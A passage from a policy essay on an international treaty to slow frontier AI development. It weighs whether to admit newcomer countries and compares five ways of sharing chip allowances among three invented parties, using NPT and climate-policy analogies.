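Safety is another argument for keeping latecomers out. Leicht and Singer warn that almost as much risk would remain if even one major AI developer defected from a slowdown. Each new developer could also defect, and inspectors would have to watch it too.

But inspectors look for buildings, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is equally easy to find whether it has one owner or fifty. Checking what fifty owners do with their chips takes more work, but a treaty could admit newcomers and require them to use large, declared sites. Large holders can also cheat on a larger scale. If A secretly diverted 5% of its chips to banned training, those 500,000 chips would be five times C's entire stock. Exclusion may also keep countries outside the treaty, as it did with India and the NPT.

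### Five ways to let latecomers in

The figures below use the three invented parties and their combined total of 12.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Remedy | Example | Cost to A | Why A might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging ceilings | All three limits move in equal steps to about 4 million over ten years | Its limit falls by about 600,000 a year | It never has to switch off a working chip |
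| Reserve for entrants | Each party gives up 5% of its allowance | 500,000, once | That equals three months of its retirements |
| Auctions | A's government rents out all its allowances every year | Its companies pay about $15 billion a year | Its government keeps the money |
| Guaranteed access | A offers to rent 500,000 H100-equivalents to countries with few chips | Less say over who uses 5% of its stock | It could earn about $14 billion a year in rent |
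| Expiry of replacement rights | A may replace all retired chips for five years, then half | 1 million a year from the sixth year | It keeps its full capacity for five years |

**Converging ceilings** come from climate policy, where Aubrey Meyer proposed a similar plan, contraction and convergence. High emitters get larger shares at first, and everyone moves towards equal shares over time. In the example, A's limit falls more slowly than its chips wear out, even if they last ten years instead of five. After five years A would have 7 million, B 3 million and C 2.1 million, so A's lead over B would have shrunk from 5:1 to about 2.3:1. Both would know from the start when A's lead would end. Equal shares per person would be much harder for a rich country with a small population to accept.

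A 5% reserve, similar to the EU's reserve of emission permits for new plants, would come to 605,000. If C received all of it, C's limit would rise to 700,000. Established chip owners might create subsidiaries to claim a reserve meant for newcomers, so eligibility would have to depend on who controls each applicant.

**Auctions** work better between companies than between countries. Inside A, an entrant could bid on the same terms as a cloud company that already owned millions of chips. The cost in the table assumes the earlier figure of $1,500 a year per unit of allowance. In an auction between countries, C would probably lose to A every time unless the treaty limited how much each party could buy. The treaty could also give C some of the proceeds.

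**Guaranteed access** costs A least, because A keeps its chips and gets paid for their use. C would have to raise the money for the rental, which is priced here at September 2026 rates for H100s. It would also have to trust A not to cut it off in a dispute. The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology shows that a vague guarantee may be worth little. A firmer guarantee would let C install the same capacity itself, above its normal limit, if A stopped the service.

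**Expiry of replacement rights** lets A get full use of the chips it has already bought, which fits Knight's argument fairly well. If A could replace only half its retired chips from the sixth year, it would have 5 million after ten years. The main danger is that A would ask for an extension as the date approached. The treaty could require the consent of the parties with few chips for any extension, so that they kept the leverage that most NPT members gave up in 1995.

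A leader would accept any of these only in return for a limit on its rivals, which it couldn't get alone. As Rhodium Group describes the debate, Americans who want to slow frontier AI think the United States can risk doing so only if China slows down too. How much Washington would concede depends on what it expects to happen without a treaty. Rhodium Group's ratios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and Chinese chip production. If American officials expected 3:1, they would give up little by accepting a gradual schedule, but if they expected 17:1, they would probably insist on keeping their lead. The two governments may find it easier to agree while neither can be confident which forecast is right.
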